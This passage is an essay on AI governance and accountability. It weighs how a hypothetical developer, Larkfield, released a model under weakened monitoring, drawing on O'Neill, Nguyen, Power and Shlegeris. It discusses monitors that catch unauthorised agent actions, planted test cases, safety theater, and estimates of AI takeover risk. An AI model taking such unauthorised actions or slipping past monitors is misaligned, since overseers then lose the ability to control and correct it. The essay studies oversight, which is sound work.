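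Disclosure also cannot cover future conduct, because it has not happened yet. Larkfield promises to restore full monitoring on March 30, and nothing it publishes on March 2 can record whether it does. Its logs will eventually show this, but by then customers will have been using L-4 for a month. A history of kept promises is some evidence that Larkfield will keep this one, though weaker evidence if this promise turns out to be harder to keep than the earlier ones, for example because the new servers arrive late.

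### O'Neill: trust in the right places

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) writes that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," but that guarantees are always incomplete. She concludes that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, rather than simply trust more. To do this, they need evidence they can assess.

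Publication may not supply such evidence. O'Neill thinks it can produce so much unsorted information that people are confused unless someone they already trust sorts it. Publication also removes secrecy, but it is deception that damages trust. It may even encourage deception, since people who know that everything they write will become public may write bland references or play down sensitive findings. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to its source, check it and ask questions.

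In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that systems of accountability have two purposes, and that evidence suited to one may not suit the other. Managers and boards use the evidence to hold people to account, while the public uses it to decide whom to trust. Her example is medical consent forms, which protect doctors from liability but are often too complex for patients to understand. A patient might trust a doctor more after a short, honest explanation, but that wouldn't meet the formal requirements. Larkfield's full file has the same weakness. A regulator could use the monitor's code and the planted cases, but most customers would learn more from questioning the head of safety for ten minutes.

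O'Neill's evidence that accountability has failed is less convincing. She points out that trust, as measured by polls, fell during the decades when institutions became more accountable. This is only a correlation, and she warns that polls are a poor guide to trust, because people who say they distrust an institution often keep relying on it. Her argument about information that people can't assess is sound without the polls.

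### Nguyen: reasons that outsiders can follow

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimates the harm. She worried that experts would invent reasons to give the public and carry on as before. He argues that closer supervision also changes what experts do, because many of their real reasons make sense only to people with the same training.

Nguyen describes three effects, which he calls deception, limitation and guidance. Members of the US Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because the plays it funded sold few tickets. Under loose oversight, such an agency could fund the plays it considered best and make up a reason the public would accept afterwards (deception). But ticket sales are public, so it might have to consider only plays that would sell reasonably well and pick the best of those (limitation). Eventually it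 might choose plays because they would sell (guidance). He cites research that found this last effect in American law schools. Administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most had made the rankings their main goal.

Larkfield's head of safety objected that customers would give L-4 access to more systems than staff had. This is an experienced person's judgement, without figures to support it. A company that has to defend every decision in public may start to favour objections backed by figures, and staff may stop raising those that rest on judgement alone.

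Nguyen's argument is mainly about disclosure to the general public, and he expects less distortion when experts answer to other experts. He also accepts that aggressive scrutiny may be necessary where the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption. The stakes are high in frontier AI, and its developers profit from risks that fall partly on other people, which is reason enough for suspicion.

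Nguyen's argument also assumes that there is real expertise to protect. Outsiders can recognise good bridge builders because their bridges stay up, which he calls a "litmus test". Nobody has a comparable record of preventing AI catastrophes, so it is hard to know whose intuitions deserve protection. Nguyen takes a partial solution from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in which people begin with experts whose success they can see, then rely on the specialists whom those experts trust in neighbouring fields. In AI, they could begin with security researchers who have broken into well-guarded systems. Anyone can recognise that skill, and these researchers' opinion of a monitor is worth having even if they can't say how a future model will behave.

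### Power: trust moves to the auditor

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, named this growth of checking in his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*. He argued that audit still requires trust, but in the inspectors rather than the people who do the work. Inspectors often examine an organisation's systems of control more closely than the work itself, so a company can pass by keeping good records of a poor process.

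When the pamphlet appeared, Power wrote in The Independent that demanding audits were necessary because fraud and waste tend to grow without outside oversight. He objected that Britain had adopted a narrow idea of audit and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

An auditor may also need someone to vouch for it. *Can Audit (still) be trusted?* argues that Britain's four largest accounting firms needed political and legal bodies to restore their legitimacy after the financial crisis. Nguyen sees the same problem with expert regulators, because the public must either trust them or demand that they justify themselves in terms it can follow.

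Outsiders who can check some of the evidence still have less to take on faith, and for the rest they can rely on someone with less reason than the developer to mislead them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkfield misstates an important figure and a 10% chance that an assessor would miss the error. The assessor then reduces a customer's chance of being misled from 10% to 1%. If the assessor depends on Larkfield for access and is lenient enough to miss half of such errors, the chance is 5%, which is still half of what it would be without an assessor.

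O'Neill and Nguyen could accept most of this reply. O'Neill asks for claims that people can check, and Nguyen sees checking as a safeguard that helps people build better relationships of trust, "not a replacement for trust". The reply is strongest for facts. An assessor can confirm how many planted cases the monitor caught, but whether the early release was reasonable depends on whether one in 200 missed actions leads to disaster or one in 1,000. A customer could confirm every checkable figure and still not know whether Larkfield had estimated that risk correctly.

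### Who can act on a disclosure?

Even if everyone who reads Larkfield's file thinks the company took too much risk, Larkfield can ignore them unless one of them has some power over it.

The American state laws set no minimum level of monitoring, so an attorney general who read the file might find only an honest account of lawful conduct. The European Commission, by contrast, can require stronger safeguards. Business customers can leave or insist on full monitoring in their next contract, but strangers whose systems L-4 might damage can do neither. O'Neill points out that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust, so a developer can't treat the public's silence as consent.

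Buck Shlegeris argues in the Redwood Research post on the safety-usefulness model that employees' threats to resign may be the most efficient kind of pressure on a company. Staff who are hard to replace can negotiate for the changes that reduce risk most for a given sacrifice, and they can see from inside whether the company makes those changes.

Once employees leave, they lose both advantages, though they may be able to speak more freely. John Thornhill wrote in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said that these companies didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted. For a time, OpenAI and Anthropic kept some former employees quiet with severance agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Some of Anthropic's also barred them from mentioning the agreement.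 Both companies backed away from the practice in 2024, after it became public.

Refusal works best when a decision needs the consent of the person who refuses. Larkfield's head of safety could only object, and the chief executive went ahead. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs recommend giving each of several senior leaders a veto. A similar rule for releases would have given Larkfield's head of safety the power to block the release. However, a chief executive who appoints the people with vetoes can choose people who are likely to agree.

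### Does outside pressure reward the wrong safeguards?

Shlegeris argues that a developer under outside pressure will do whatever satisfies the people applying it, which may not be what reduces risk most. Outside assessors focus on points they can justify to their audience, and legislators have to choose safeguards in advance, partly based on how easy they are to verify. The developer then puts effort into what he calls "safety theater". Employees can cause the same problem if their criticisms are poorly informed.

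Suppose newspapers rank developers by the share of sessions they monitor, and a company expects 100 serious unauthorised actions. A quick screen of every session would catch 40 of them. A strong monitor on the riskiest half of sessions, where 80 of the actions occur, would catch 90% of those, or 72. The company would score twice as high with the quick screen, even though it would miss 60 actions instead of 28.

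Nguyen's cases show that this happens outside AI. For years, Charity Navigator rated American charities largely on how little they spent on staff and administration. The measure seemed sensible to donors, so charities competed to cut these expenses, even after the cuts began to hurt their work. Heart surgery report cards likewise improved the published figures while the sickest patients did worse.

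The record in AI is more mixed. OpenAI expanded its monitoring under heavy outside pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, and the monitors detected September's breach within minutes. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop agents from damaging its systems, so outside pressure may not fully explain the improvement.

Anthropic's hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are a closer test, because the public outcry was explicitly about their being hidden. By Shlegeris's measure, replacing them with visible ones may have been a bad trade, since users risked more refusals for no clear gain in safety. But the critics also wanted Anthropic to tell users when it was restricting the model. Outsiders sometimes ask for things, such as honesty, that a comparison of safety and usefulness leaves out.

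Shlegeris expects that a law capping the risk itself would work better, because a company would then choose whatever measures reduced that risk most efficiently. But he doubts that any government will pass a cap that works. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that accepted this estimate would do something far more drastic than set a cap. He also thinks a company that claimed to be under the cap would almost certainly have got its risk assessment wrong.

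This objection depends heavily on his very high estimate, which the post doesn't try to justify. It also applies less to harms that happen often enough to count. A regulator could limit how many serious unauthorised actions get past Larkfield's monitor in a quarter and let the company choose how to stay below the limit, as long as someone other than the company counted them.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

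A safety framework states in advance what a company will do, which is supposed to reduce reliance on its future conduct. But the company can usually change the framework. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In 2023 the company promised to define its tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. This would have prevented it from tailoring the level 4 tests to a model it already had.

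Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, without mentioning this in its announcement or list of changes. Someone outside the company pointed it out in a forum comment. In the notes to the next version, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had published every version of the policy, so readers could always learn the current rules, but anyone who relied on the 2023 promise was trusting Anthropic not to change it.

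SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish and justify such changes. This makes quiet deletions riskier, but a company can still weaken a rule, and the notice can come too late. If Larkfield's framework had promised full monitoring, the company could have changed it on March 2, run the weaker monitor for four weeks, and published the change on March 31, after full monitoring had resumed.

Companies have good reasons to want flexibility. In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining its policy, and that applying it to a product for the first time still revealed many ambiguities. A test designed for one generation of models may measure nothing useful in the next. A developer that can never relax a rule will probably write weaker rules, and one that keeps an expensive promise may lose ground to competitors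 that never made it. People who work at these companies also say leaders should change their minds because everyone in the field is still learning.

These are good arguments for letting companies revise their rules, but not for letting them do it silently or just as a rule is about to become inconvenient. A developer could keep most of the flexibility while promising that any weaker rule will take effect only 60 days after it is published, unless an outside body agrees to an earlier date. Stronger rules could still take effect at once. Under that promise, Larkfield could have cut its monitoring on March 2 only if an outside body had agreed or if it had announced the plan in early January.

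Critics of Anthropic argue that better-drafted promises are not enough without changes to the company's governance. They say a board exists to make sure a company follows its own rules, so a board that lets executives ignore inconvenient ones needs stronger powers and explicit limits on what executives may do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body that is meant to protect the company's mission, already appoints some of its directors. But when Anthropic was considering money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give such investors "some soft power". He thought the company should hold firm if they tried to use it.

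Outsiders can't easily judge whether the trust could make the company keep its promises. When the critics wrote in late 2025, the agreement that sets out investors' rights was not public, so they couldn't tell whether the directors appointed by the trust could dismiss Amodei. If the agreement were published, competitors would learn almost nothing about building models, but the public would learn whether anyone can overrule Amodei when he decides which promises to keep.
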